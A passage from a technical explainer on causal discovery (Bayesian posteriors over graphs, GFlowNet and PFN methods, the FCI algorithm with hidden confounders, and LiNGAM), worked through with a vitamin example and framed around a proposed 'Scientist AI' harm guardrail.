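Each term counts the C(n, k) ways to choose k variables that have no causes, and the ways to include or omit an arrow from each of them to each remaining variable. The alternating signs correct for double counting. Four variables allow 800 − 288 + 32 − 1 = 543 graphs, five allow 29,281, ten allow about 4.2 × 10^18, and twenty allow about 2.3 × 10^72.

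### Why equivalent graphs tie

The integral has an exact formula for only a few kinds of model. The most common formulas are the BDe score for discrete variables and the BGe score for linear models with normal noise. Both give the same marginal likelihood to every graph in a Markov equivalence class, so the prior alone determines how the class's posterior probability is divided among its graphs.

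The tie comes partly from the way these scores treat unknown parameters. In the vitamin survey, the graphs X → Y and Y → X can each produce any joint distribution of X and Y. A BDe score might start as if we had already seen one imaginary person in each of the four cells of the table (took the vitamin and stayed well, took it and fell ill, and so on). If we use the same four imaginary people for both graphs, the graphs have equal likelihoods for every possible dataset.

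Suppose we instead treat every probability in each model as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A survey of 100 people with the frequencies given earlier would then favour Y → X, but only by odds of 51²/(41 × 61), or about 1.04 to 1. The odds would stay at about 1.04 however many people we surveyed. Stronger assumptions about the form of the mechanisms can favour one graph more strongly.

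### Averaging over the three vitamin models

Suppose a system gives probability 0.5 to the model in which the vitamin causes health, 0.25 to the one in which health causes vitamin-taking, and 0.25 to the one with a hidden confounder. Its predictions for an intervention are

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.535

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.265

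As before, more survey data would leave these figures unchanged, but a trial can change them. Suppose 100 people take the vitamin and 50 stay well, while 100 go without and 30 stay well:

| Model | Expected to stay well, with and without the vitamin | Probability before the trial | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 62 and 18 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Y causes X | 40 and 40 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
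| Hidden confounder | 50 and 30 | 0.25 | 0.984 |

The confounder model makes this result about 67 times as likely as the second model does, and about 1,360 times as likely as the first. The averaged predictions move to 0.499 and 0.301. A real system would learn less from the same trial, because it would not know the parameters in advance. The confounder model would then allow a wide range of effects, so it would not sharply predict 50 and 30.

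Before the trial, the averaged effect is 0.27, but the three models predict 0.44, 0 and 0.20. A user who sees only the average cannot tell that the models disagree. Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes searching for single hypotheses that are plausible and predict harm. The system would reject an action if it found a hypothesis H for which P(H, harm | action, data) exceeded a threshold. People could then see the reason for a refusal, but the system could miss a risk spread across equivalent graphs. If 100 equivalent graphs each had probability 0.001 and all predicted disaster, the total risk would be 10%, yet no single graph would reach a threshold of 1%.

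### Sampling graphs instead of listing them

For more than a handful of variables, most methods draw a sample of graphs from the posterior. The probability of an arrow is then roughly the share of sampled graphs that contain it.

The older approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from some graph and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding or removing an arrow. In the simplest version, it accepts any change that raises the posterior probability, and if a change lowers it, the program accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old. The sum over all graphs, which is infeasible to compute, cancels out of that ratio. After enough steps, the program visits each graph in proportion to its posterior, but this can take a very long time because the route from one probable graph to another may pass through much less probable ones.

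*Being Bayesian about Network Structure* (Friedman and Koller, 2003) moves the chain between orderings of the variables instead. If arrows can only run forwards in a fixed order, no cycle can arise, so each variable's parents can be chosen separately. Ten variables in a fixed order allow 2^45 graphs, or about 35 trillion, but their total score is a product of ten sums with only 1,023 terms in all. The chain also has only about 3.6 million orderings of ten variables to move between.

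Niinimäki, Parviainen and Koivisto (2012) point out in *Partial Order MCMC for Structure Discovery in Bayesian Networks* that this shortcut restricts the prior. If every ordering starts with equal weight, a graph gains weight for each ordering it fits. The fork X ← Z → Y fits two orderings, while the chains X → Z → Y and X ← Z ← Y fit one each. If one of these three graphs is true, the probability that X affects Y is therefore 1/4, whereas weighting the graphs equally would make it 1/3. Observational data can't correct the difference. Later researchers have proposed corrections, but these can require a lot of computation.

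Exact calculation can go somewhat further than listing graphs. According to Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *DiBS*, dynamic programming, which reuses the results of smaller calculations, is feasible for up to about 20 variables. Their own method, DiBS, gives up exactness and turns the search into movement through a continuous space. Each variable i has two lists of numbers, u_i for its role as a cause and v_i for its role as an effect, and the probability of an arrow from i to j is

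σ(α u_i · v_j)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The prior penalises cycles. DiBS moves a set of candidates towards higher posterior probability while pushing them apart, so that they do not all end up at the same graph. It gradually raises α until each candidate stands for one definite graph.

DiBS can also infer the parameters along with the graph, which avoids the integral over parameters and lets the mechanisms be small neural networks. It recovered graphs better than the Markov chain samplers Lorch and colleagues tried on problems with 20 variables, 100 records and neural network mechanisms, and it took a few minutes at most. But each run used only 30 candidates to represent a distribution over 10^72 possible graphs.

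### Building a graph one arrow at a time

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis et al., 2022) introduces DAG-GFlowNet, which trains a neural network to construct graphs. The network starts from a graph with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops. A filter rules out any arrow that would close a cycle. Training aims to make the network stop at each graph G with a probability proportional to its score, R(G) = P(D | G) P(G), and therefore to its posterior probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead train the network to find the graph with the highest score.

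Training pushes the network towards the following equation for every graph G and every graph G′ that has one more arrow:

R(G′) P_B(G | G′) P(stop | G) = R(G) P(G′ | G) P(stop | G′)

P_B(G | G′) is the probability that the graph before G′ was G. If G′ has k arrows, any of them could have been the last one added, so a simple choice is to set this probability to 1/k. Without this factor, graphs with many arrows would come up too often, because k arrows can be added in k! orders.

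With two variables, one can solve the equation by hand. Suppose the scores of the empty graph, X → Y and Y → X are 1, 2 and 2. The network should stop immediately with probability 0.2 and add each arrow with probability 0.4. After adding one arrow it must stop, since the other would close a cycle. For the step from the empty graph to X → Y, the left side of the equation is 2 × 1 × 0.2 and the right side is 1 × 0.4 × 1, so both are 0.4. Multiplying all the scores by the same number would not change these probabilities, so the program never has to compute the sum of the scores over all graphs. Each new arrow changes the parents of only one variable, so the program recalculates only that variable's part of the score.

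To check the program's results, Deleu and colleagues took 20 random networks of five variables, drew 100 records from each, and computed the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. The program's probabilities for individual arrows, and for one variable affecting another through any number of steps, correlated strongly with the exact ones. The program was also competitive with other methods on 20 and 50 variables, but its results varied more on 50, partly because it had not fully learned the posterior.

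The program also represented ties better than some other methods. On a set of protein measurements, it sampled several graphs from the same equivalence class, as the exact posterior would. DiBS never returned two different graphs from one class, and a third method returned only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. A system that fails to represent these ties will be overconfident about the effects of interventions.

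DAG-GFlowNet relies on BDe or BGe scores, so it can handle only simple mechanisms. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, removed this limit by having the network choose the parameters after it finishes the graph. The score becomes

R(G, θ) = P(D | G, θ) P(θ | G) P(G)

which requires no integral. In another test with five variables, the correlation between the estimated and exact probabilities of arrows was 0.998, compared with 0.737 for DiBS and less than 0.1 for two Markov chain samplers that also had to infer parameters. The typical error was about 0.02, compared with 0.31 for DiBS.

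The largest test used 61 genes and 2,628 records, and the new method predicted unseen records better than the Markov chain samplers did. But graphs in the same equivalence class can predict such records equally well, so this result is weak evidence about the direction of the arrows. The comparison with an exact posterior covered only five variables, far fewer than a model of the world would need.

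More data can also make the approximation worse. It sharpens the posterior's peaks, and adding one arrow can change the score enormously, which makes the network harder to train. In 2023, the extended method matched the shape of the posterior well with 100 protein records, but with 4,200 it underestimated the probabilities of the graphs it sampled.

### Networks that answer without naming a graph

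A GFlowNet of this kind needs new training for each dataset. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, train a network once and then apply it to datasets it has never seen. They use a prior-data fitted network (PFN), which learns from simulated datasets to make predictions about new ones. Training repeats the following steps millions of times:

1. Draw an SCM at random from a prior.
2. Simulate a table of observations from it.
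3. Intervene on one variable in the same SCM and simulate the outcomes.
4. Show the network the table and the intervention, and train it to predict the outcomes.

The network is never given the SCM that produced a table. Many SCMs could have produced the same table, so the network's best prediction is the average of their predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose half the simulations that matched the vitamin survey came from the first vitamin model and a quarter came from each of the other two. A perfectly trained network would then output 0.535 for do(X=1), without listing any of the three models.

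Do-PFN has 7.3 million parameters and was trained for 48 hours on one graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on simulated data from six kinds of graph, most of which allow the effect to be calculated. It did about as well as methods given the true graph, and better than an otherwise similar network trained only to predict observations. In the one case where a hidden confounder made the effect unidentifiable, it gave a wide range of outcomes, about as wide as it should have been. They also report good results on two real datasets, but they calculated the "correct" answers from graphs that researchers already accept, so those tests could not reveal a mistake in the graphs.

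*CausalPFN* relies on a narrower prior. Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues (2025) trained it only on simulations that satisfy ignorability, meaning that nothing unrecorded influences both the treatment and the outcome. Given only X and Y from the vitamin survey, the ideal answer under that prior would be an effect of 0.44, and a larger survey would only increase confidence in that answer. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) reports that CausalPFN has 18.8 million parameters and processes a dataset of several hundred records in about 0.03 seconds.

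The difference between the two priors shows up in a comparison from *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026). In one setting, the data include the confounders. In the other, a confounder is hidden, but one can still work out the effect because the treatment acts only through a recorded intermediate variable (the "front-door" setting). Lower scores are better:

| Method | Confounders recorded | Front-door setting |
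|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.208 | 0.485 |
| Do-PFN | 0.360 | 0.368 |
| Best method listed for that setting | 0.143 | 0.227 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled when the confounder was hidden, while Do-PFN's hardly changed. Neither was as accurate as a method suited to the setting, but choosing such a method requires knowing something about the graph.

Researchers disagree about whether these networks can show when an effect is unidentifiable. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) claims that all existing causal PFNs give a single estimate with no indication of how reliable it is. That claim does not fit Do-PFN, which gives a full distribution. But a wide distribution could come from a hidden confounder or from noisy outcomes, and Do-PFN's output does not distinguish the two.

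For a Scientist AI, the larger drawback is that people cannot inspect the causes behind an answer. Robertson and colleagues think Do-PFN may infer the graph internally before calculating the effect, but they have not checked this. *DCD-PFN* (2026) criticises this black-box approach and trains a PFN to output the causal structure instead.

### When the true model is not among the candidates

Bayes' rule compares candidate models only with one another. If the true model is not among them, the posterior generally concentrates on the candidate closest to the true distribution and can assign it a probability near 1.

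Suppose the system had never considered a hidden confounder, and gave probability 2/3 to "X causes Y" and 1/3 to "Y causes X". The trial above would raise the probability of "Y causes X" to 0.91, because its predictions of 40 and 40 are closer to the observed 50 and 30 than the other model's predictions of 62 and 18. The system would then be fairly sure that the vitamin does nothing, although it raises everyone's chance of staying well by 0.20. With ten times as many people and the same rates, the odds in favour of the wrong model would be trillions to one.

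In that larger trial, a researcher could notice the problem by comparing the prediction of 400 and 400 with the result of 500 and 300. A survey would not reveal the problem, since both wrong models fit the survey data perfectly. The graph samplers described above can make this error because they consider only graphs of the recorded variables. Deleu and colleagues (2022) left hidden variables to future work, and Lorch and colleagues warn that it is often impossible to test whether unmeasured confounders are absent.

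The Scientist AI's prior is broad enough that it should include the true model, but the network that approximates the posterior may still give that model almost no probability. Bengio considers this the most serious kind of error, since including a false hypothesis would usually just make the system too cautious. It is also hard to detect by sampling, because the network will almost never generate the true model, so the error won't be corrected.

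He proposes training the network on both its own hypotheses and those from a more exploratory source, and making sure it considers every theory in the scientific literature. The network could then miss only theories that people have also missed. That would probably cover the vitamin example, since doctors know that healthy people may be more likely to take vitamins, but it would help less with an action that nobody has studied.

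## Causal discovery when common causes are hidden

A program that considers only graphs of the recorded variables can become certain of a graph that is wrong. Suppose that pollen gives some people a runny nose and makes them tired, and that late nights make people tired and give them dark circles under their eyes. A survey records the runny noses, the tiredness and the dark circles, but not the pollen or the late nights. In the data, runny noses and dark circles are independent of each other, and each is correlated with tiredness. Only one causal graph of the three recorded variables implies this pattern:

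runny nose → tiredness ← dark circles

*Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) uses a case of this form to show how the PC algorithm goes wrong when confounders are hidden. PC would return this graph, which implies that treating the dark circles would make people less tired.

*How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) raises the question of whether a posterior over such graphs would at least remain uncertain. Here the graph's posterior probability approaches 1 as the survey grows, because the graph fits the data perfectly and has fewer arrows than any other graph that does.

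In other cases, no graph of the recorded variables fits. Suppose an interest in health, which nobody records, leads people both to take a vitamin and to exercise. Coupons lead some people to take the vitamin, and living near a gym leads some to exercise:

coupon → vitamin ← interest in health → exercise ← gym nearby

Vitamin-taking and exercise are then correlated. But coupons are independent of exercise, and living near a gym is independent of vitamin-taking. If taking the vitamin led people to exercise, people with coupons would exercise more. If exercise led people to take the vitamin, people near gyms would take it more. Assuming faithfulness, neither causes the other, so something hidden must affect both. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995), in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, show that no causal graph of the four recorded variables alone produces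 this pattern. Observational data can therefore sometimes reveal that a hidden confounder exists.

### Ancestral graphs and their edge marks

Richardson and Spirtes (2002), in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models*, introduced a kind of graph that leaves out the hidden variables but keeps track of their effects on the recorded ones. For any SCM without feedback, one can construct its maximal ancestral graph (MAG) in two steps. First, join two recorded variables with an edge if they remain dependent whichever other recorded variables one conditions on. Then mark both ends of each edge. The end at X gets a tail if X causes Y, directly or through other variables, and an arrowhead if it does not. So X → Y means that X causes Y and Y does not cause X, while X ↔ Y means that neither causes the other. (These meanings change slightly if the variables affect who enters the data, which is discussed below.)

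Formally, a MAG is a graph with three kinds of edge (→, ↔ and —) that meets four conditions:

- no path along the arrows returns to its starting point;
- if X ↔ Y, no path along the arrows leads from either one to the other;
- if X — Y, no arrowhead points at X or Y;
- any two variables without an edge between them are independent given some set of the others.

The first three conditions make the graph ancestral, and the fourth makes it maximal. The rule for reading independences from the graph is almost the same as d-separation, except that a variable counts as a collider on a path whenever both of its edges on the path have arrowheads at it, so ↔ edges can form colliders too.

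Each SCM has one MAG, but infinitely many SCMs share each MAG because an SCM can have any number of hidden variables. A MAG also loses some information because it has at most one edge between two variables. Zhang (2007) points out in *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs with Latent Variables* that X → Y does not rule out a hidden confounder of X and Y. The vitamin models with and without the hidden confounder therefore have the same MAG, although the vitamin's effect is 0.20 in one and 0.44 in the other. The five possible graphs for two correlated variables reduce to three MAGs: X → Y, X ← Y and X ↔ Y.

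Several MAGs may imply the same independences, just as several ordinary causal graphs may. A partial ancestral graph (PAG) summarises such a class. It shows a tail or an arrowhead where every MAG in the class has that mark, and a circle where they differ. If nothing recorded affects who enters the data, its edges mean the following:

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, and there may also be a hidden confounder |
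| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X, but X may or may not cause Y |
| X o–o Y | The independences do not settle either direction |

### The FCI algorithm

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines designed the FCI ("fast causal inference") algorithm, which they published in 1993, to find causal relations when confounders may be hidden. Its output can be read as a PAG. The algorithm has five steps:

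1. Join every pair of variables with an o–o edge. Test whether each pair is independent, first on its own, then given one neighbour of either variable, then given two, and so on. If a test finds independence, delete the edge and record the set of variables that separated the pair.
2. Find every trio X, Z, Y in which Z is joined to both X and Y, but X and Y are not joined to each other. If Z is not in the set that separated X and Y, mark it as a collider by putting arrowheads at Z on both edges.
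3. Test the remaining edges again with larger conditioning sets, and delete any edge whose two variables turn out to be independent.
4. Turn all the marks back into circles and repeat step 2 on the smaller graph.
5. Apply a list of orientation rules until none of them changes anything.

Without hidden variables, step 3 would be unnecessary, because two variables with no arrow between them are always independent given the direct causes of one of them. A case based on one from Colombo and colleagues shows how this can fail. Let A to E be recorded and L1 and L2 hidden, with these arrows:

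A ← L1 → B ← C → D ← L2 → E, together with B → E and D → A

To separate A from E, one must condition on B and D, which block the routes A ← L1 → B → E and A ← D ← L2 → E. But B and D are colliders on the long path in the first line, so conditioning on both opens that path, and one must also condition on C to close it. C has no edge to A or E in the graph, so step 1 never includes it when testing this pair. Step 3 does, because it considers every variable reachable from A or E along a path whose intermediate variables are each either a collider or part of a triangle.

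The most useful orientation rule applies when X is joined to both W and Y, but W and Y are not joined to each other. If the edge between W and X has an arrowhead at X, and step 2 did not find X to be a collider, then the edge between X and Y must be X → Y. Other rules prevent cycles or use longer paths.

The original rules find every arrowhead that the MAGs in a class share, but they miss some of the shared tails. Zhang added the missing rules and proved in *On the completeness of orientation rules for causal discovery* (2008) that the full set is complete, meaning that for every remaining circle, some MAG in the class has a tail there and another has an arrowhead. Given faithfulness and correct answers about every independence, no method that uses only independences could determine more of the marks.

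### What FCI finds with two variables and with four

Suppose first that the only recorded variables are X and Y, and that they are correlated. The only possible test detects this dependence, so FCI keeps the edge. There is no third variable to form a collider, and none of the rules applies. FCI returns X o–o Y, which is consistent with all five graphs. If the records show that X came before Y, we can replace the circle at Y with an arrowhead by hand and get X o→ Y. The correlation may still come from X causing Y, from a hidden confounder or from both.

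Suppose we add two variables to X (taking the vitamin) and Y (staying well). W records whether a person received a coupon for the vitamin, and Z records whether the nearest shop stocks it. Suppose also that the tests find that W and Z are independent, that each is independent of Y given X, and that every other pair of variables remains dependent in every test that could delete its edge.

FCI starts with six edges and deletes W–Z, W–Y and Z–Y. Since X was not needed to separate W from Z, step 2 makes X a collider between them. X was needed to separate W from Y, so it is not a collider between those two, and the rule above gives X → Y. The result is

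W o→ X ←o Z and X → Y

Spirtes and colleagues show that X causes Y in every causal graph consistent with these independences, whatever hidden variables the graph contains. The circles at W and Z remain because, for example, the coupon might affect vitamin-taking or only share a hidden cause with it.

The pattern also rules out a hidden confounder of X and Y. Suppose a hidden variable U caused both X and Y, in addition to the arrow from X to Y. Then X would be a collider on the path from W through X and U to Y, because the edge from W has an arrowhead at X. Conditioning on X would open that path and make W and Y dependent given X, contrary to what the tests found. The argument depends on the arrowhead at X, which we need Z to establish. If X caused W instead, X would not be a collider on this path and U could go undetected.

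The original vitamin example, which does have a hidden confounder, shows the difference. Let a coin toss decide who gets a coupon, and let

P(X=1 | U, W) = 0.1 + 0.6U + 0.2W

Averaged over the coupons, this gives the same figures as before. Among people who take the vitamin, 75% of those with a coupon are robust, compared with 87.5% of those without, because the coupon persuades some less healthy people to take it. Hence

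P(Y=1 | X=1, W=1) = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60

P(Y=1 | X=1, W=0) = 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.65

With enough data, FCI would detect this difference and keep an edge between W and Y, although the coupon affects health only through the vitamin. It would then leave circles at both ends of the edge between X and Y.

In *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery*, Mani, Spirtes and Cooper (2006) call the four-variable pattern a Y structure and describe a way to search for it by scoring graphs that contain no hidden variables. In *Causal Reasoning with Ancestral Graphs*, Zhang (2008) extends Pearl's methods for calculating the results of interventions to ancestral graphs. When X → Y comes from a Y structure, the calculation reduces to P(y | do(x)) = P(y | x). A guardrail could then use survey figures to predict what would happen if everyone took the vitamin, provided that someone has recorded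 two suitable influences on X and the independences really hold.

### How errors spread

FCI has to decide from a limited sample whether two variables are independent, and one mistake can put the wrong mark on another edge. Take the coupon example again, with only W, X and Y recorded. Overall, 42% of people with coupons stay well, compared with 38% of those without. If FCI's tests use the common 1% significance level, a survey of 1,000 people will miss this difference about 90% of the time. FCI will then delete the edge between W and Y without needing X to separate them. Step 2 will therefore treat X as a collider:

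W o→ X ←o Y

This graph wrongly implies that the vitamin does not cause good health. With unlimited data, FCI would correctly leave circles on every edge. The chance of missing the difference falls to about 38% with 5,000 people and 7% with 10,000.

In 2003, Robins and his co-authors showed that, for many discovery methods, no fixed sample size limits the worst-case error. *Error probabilities for inference of causal directions* (Zhang, 2008) gives a similar negative result for the simpler task of orienting the arrows when we already know which variables are joined.

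Running many tests makes mistakes more likely, because a single false finding of independence is enough to delete an edge. If each of 50 tests had a 2% chance of missing a real dependence, and the errors were unrelated, the edge would be deleted 64% of the time. Ramsey, Andrews and Spirtes (2025), in *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery*, call this the repeated testing problem. The result can also depend on the order of the tests, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) describes "stable" versions of FCI that address this.

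### Faster and more accurate variants

In the worst case, FCI's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, even if each variable has only a few neighbours. Step 3 takes most of the time. If any of 25 variables might be needed to separate a pair, there are about 34 million possible conditioning sets. Colombo and colleagues found that mistakes make the search slower, because false arrowheads create extra colliders, which add variables to the sets that step 3 has to search. Requiring stronger evidence before marking a collider made those sets much smaller.

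They also proposed RFCI ("really fast causal inference"), which skips step 3 and instead runs a few extra tests before orienting edges. It may keep an edge that FCI would delete, but with perfect information about independences, its tails and arrowheads are still correct. In simulations with such information on 3,000 random graphs of 15 to 25 variables, including hidden ones, FCI and RFCI gave different results for only 6 graphs, each time differing by a single edge.

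On graphs of 500 variables, about 450 of them observed, RFCI took about 40 seconds and the fastest modified versions of FCI took about 10,000 seconds. With samples of 1,000 records, RFCI and the other methods that finished made similar numbers of mistakes in both edges and marks.

GFCI ("greedy fast causal inference") uses a score to reduce the number of tests. It first searches for the ordinary causal graphs that best fit all the data, then deletes edges and adds marks as FCI does. According to *A Hybrid Causal Search Algorithm for Latent Variable Models* (2016), FCI and RFCI often do poorly on small samples, and GFCI was more accurate than either on simulated data and only slightly slower than RFCI.

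Ramsey and colleagues take this idea further with FCIT, which uses the current graph to work out which variables should block every open path between a pair, and tests those instead of trying every set of neighbours. FCIT also checks that its output is a valid PAG, which earlier versions of FCI did not guarantee on finite samples. They report that FCIT gave the best balance of precision and reliability among their new methods.

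They compare it with a deliberately simple method called LV-Dumb, which finds the best-scoring ordinary causal graph and returns the PAG for that graph. LV-Dumb doesn't test for hidden confounders and can't produce a ↔ edge, yet in simulations it was often as accurate as more complex methods, or more so. This suggests that overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a method detects hidden causes. Missing a confounder may matter much more than other mistakes for a system that has to estimate the effects of actions.

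### When the data leave some people out

Correlations can also arise from how people enter or leave a dataset, which is called selection bias. Zhang retells an example by Chris Meek in which a randomised trial tests a useless drug with unpleasant side effects. The side effects are worse for sicker patients, so these patients are more likely to drop out of the treatment group.

In an invented example, half of each group is sick, and 40% of sick patients and 80% of the others recover regardless of treatment. If half of the sick patients in the treatment group drop out, the recovery rate among those who remain is 67%, compared with 60% in the control group. Adding more patients would not remove this difference. Researchers could remove it by comparing the groups as the coin toss originally assigned them, if they could find out what happened to the dropouts.

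To allow for selection bias, we have to weaken the meaning of the marks. A tail at X on an edge to Y now means that X causes Y or affects who is in the data. An arrowhead at X means that X does neither. The MAG for the trial is "treatment → recovery", which is correct in this weaker sense because the treatment affects who stays. An X — Y edge can appear only if both variables affect selection. A ↔ edge no longer proves that there is a hidden common cause.

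The conclusion that X causes Y in the four-variable example still holds after this change. The arrowhead at X on the edge from W shows that X does not affect selection, so the tail at X on the edge to Y must mean X causes Y. The claim that there is no confounding is less secure. According to *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022), a Y structure rules out confounding if there is no selection bias, and a stricter pattern, the extended Y structure, rules it out even when selection bias is possible.

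FCI often cannot determine how the selection happened. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) notes this ambiguity and argues for studying selection as part of the process that produced the data, rather than only as a source of error. This matters for a system that learns from text because people are more likely to write about some events than others.

### Scoring and sampling models with hidden causes

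FCI does not assign a probability to each of the remaining graphs, so its output is not enough for a system that averages over theories. Researchers have begun to develop methods that score or sample models with explicit hidden variables, but these methods need further assumptions.

*Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (2026) searches exhaustively for the best-scoring structure under assumptions about how the hidden variables affect the measurements. It considers only one graph of the hidden variables from each equivalence class, since the others would get the same score, and then tries every way of assigning groups of measurements to them. The number of ordered groupings grows quickly with the number of measurements, reaching about 102 million for ten measurements if group size is unlimited. *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed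 Linear Causal Models* (2025) calls exact search inefficient and instead improves a structure step by step, which is more practical for larger problems.

*Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* (2025) is closer to what a Scientist AI would need. Its method, BayCausal, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample causal graphs and the effects of hidden confounders together. The prior favours simple graphs by giving some probability to each effect being exactly zero. The method is also designed to infer the number of hidden confounders. Identifying their effects requires non-normal noise and restrictions on which variables each confounder affects. The shape of the noise distribution can provide information about causes that is not available from independences between variables.

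### What would settle the circles

Even when FCI returns a ↔ edge, the edge does not show how many hidden variables are responsible, what they are, or how strongly they act. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) distinguishes detecting confounding from identifying the confounders, which requires further information, such as how they influence the measurements.

Experiments can settle many of the circles. If X o→ Y in the survey, randomising X will show whether it affects Y. Comparing the trial with the survey can also reveal a confounder that the MAG does not show. In the vitamin example, the figures are 50% in the trial and 62% in the survey, and they would be equal if there were nothing hidden and no selection. But dropouts can distort a trial too, and *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* (2025) argues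 that the standard way to learn graphs from experiments fails when selection happens after treatment.

When experiments are impossible, recording more variables may help. Recording two independent influences on X could complete a Y structure, and a researcher who measured the suspected confounder could condition on it. Expert knowledge can also fill in some of the marks. Wang, Qin and Zhou (2022), in *Sound and Complete Causal Identification with Latent Variables Given Local Background Knowledge*, give complete rules for deducing what else follows from certain facts about individual variables supplied by experiments or experts.

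## Telling cause from effect by the form of the mechanism

When only X and Y are recorded, independence tests cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X, because the two graphs are Markov equivalent. But if we assume that causal mechanisms have a particular form, the shape of the joint distribution can show which variable is the cause.

### Linear effects with non-normal noise

*A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) introduced LiNGAM, the best-known method of this kind. LiNGAM assumes that each variable is a linear function of its direct causes plus noise, and that the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian (not normally distributed). It also assumes no feedback and no hidden confounders.

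For example, let X and E be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let

Y := X + E

If we regress Y on X, the slope is 1 and the residual is E, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y instead, the slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(Y) = (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2, and the residual is

R = X − Y/2 = (X − E)/2

Like any regression residual, R is uncorrelated with the regressor, Y, but it is not independent of Y. If Y = 2, then X and E must both be 1, so R = 0. If Y = 0, then E = −X, so R = X and can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. A linear model in which Y causes X would therefore need noise whose spread depends on Y. LiNGAM rules out such noise, which leaves X → Y.

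This asymmetry disappears if X and E are both normal. Suppose they also have equal variances. R is still uncorrelated with Y, but because the two are now jointly normal, they are also independent. So X = Y/2 + R is now a valid linear model with independent noise, and the data fit both directions perfectly. In a plot of X against E, uniform variables fill a square, and normal ones form a round cloud. Taking the sum and the difference amounts to turning the plot by 45 degrees, which puts the square on its corner but leaves the cloud looking the same. The Darmois–Skitovich theorem implies that if either X or E is not normal, a linear model with independent noise can fit in only one direction.

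For more than two variables, LiNGAM uses independent component analysis, a technique that separates mixed signals into independent sources. In the example, it would find that X and Y − X are independent, but not which is the noise of which variable. The expression for each variable's noise must include that variable. X does not include Y, so X must be its own noise and Y − X must be the noise of Y, which gives Y = X + noise. Shimizu and colleagues prove that when there is no feedback, exactly one such matching exists for any number of variables.

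LiNGAM does not need to assume faithfulness. In the invented equations for the prison payments, a collider model fitted the data perfectly because the noise was normal. With uniform noise, the collider model's residual would still be uncorrelated with crime but no longer independent of it. LiNGAM could then recover the direct effect of −6, even though payments and crime are uncorrelated.

Shimizu and colleagues tested the program on simulated data that had ten variables and met all the assumptions. It wrongly added or left out 20% of the possible arrows with 1,000 records and 7% with 10,000. They also tried it on 22 real time series, such as share prices and river flows. They cut each series into windows of three to seven consecutive values and checked whether the program could work out the order of the values in time. It found the correct order in five series and the reverse order in nine.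 In one series it found no effects, and in seven its answers were inconsistent.

They had chosen a varied set of series, expecting many of them to break the assumptions. Some of the reversals can be explained by share prices being close to a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step. The direction of time cannot be inferred from such data. But the program's answers were as consistent for the nine series it reversed as for the five it got right, so consistency did not indicate accuracy.

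### Linear models with a hidden confounder

A hidden confounder makes the noise terms dependent, so the basic version of LiNGAM no longer applies. Hoyer, Shimizu and Kerminen (2006), in *Estimation of linear, non-gaussian causal models*, take up this case. A small example shows what the data can still reveal. Let U be hidden, let U, N_X and N_Y be independent and non-normal with equal variances, and let

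X := U + N_X

Y := 0.5X + U + N_Y

Substituting for X gives Y = 1.5U + 0.5N_X + N_Y. A unit of U therefore adds 1 to X and 1.5 to Y, a unit of N_X adds 1 to X and 0.5 to Y, and N_Y changes only Y. With unlimited data on X and Y, we could learn these three patterns, but not which source produces each one.

The patterns are enough to settle the direction. One source changes Y alone and none changes X alone. If Y caused X, it would be the other way round, and if neither caused the other, there would be one source of each kind. (This does require faithfulness, because two influences of the same source could cancel.)

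The size of the effect remains ambiguous. We cannot tell which of the two sources that reach both variables is the confounder and which is X's own noise. If we swap them, the equations become

X := N′ + U′

Y := 1.5X − U′ + N_Y

where N′ is the old U and U′ is the old N_X. This model fits the data equally well, so the effect of X on Y is either 0.5 or 1.5. An ordinary regression gives a slope of 1, which is wrong in both cases. A Bayesian system could average over the two models, and even this is an improvement on the normal case, in which the effect could be any number at all.

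### Curves, distortions and equal variances

Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models*, allow the effect to follow a curve:

Y := f(X) + E

Here E is independent of X and may be normal. Changing X shifts the distribution of Y without changing its shape. In the reverse direction, the shape of X's distribution usually changes with Y. Suppose Y := X² + E, where the noise is small and X is equally likely to be positive or negative. When Y is near 0, X is near 0, but when Y is near 1, X is near either 1 or −1. X therefore can't be written as a function of Y plus noise of a fixed shape.

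We can also state exactly what a reverse model would require. Let π(x, y) be the logarithm of the joint density. If X = g(Y) + E′, with E′ independent of Y, then

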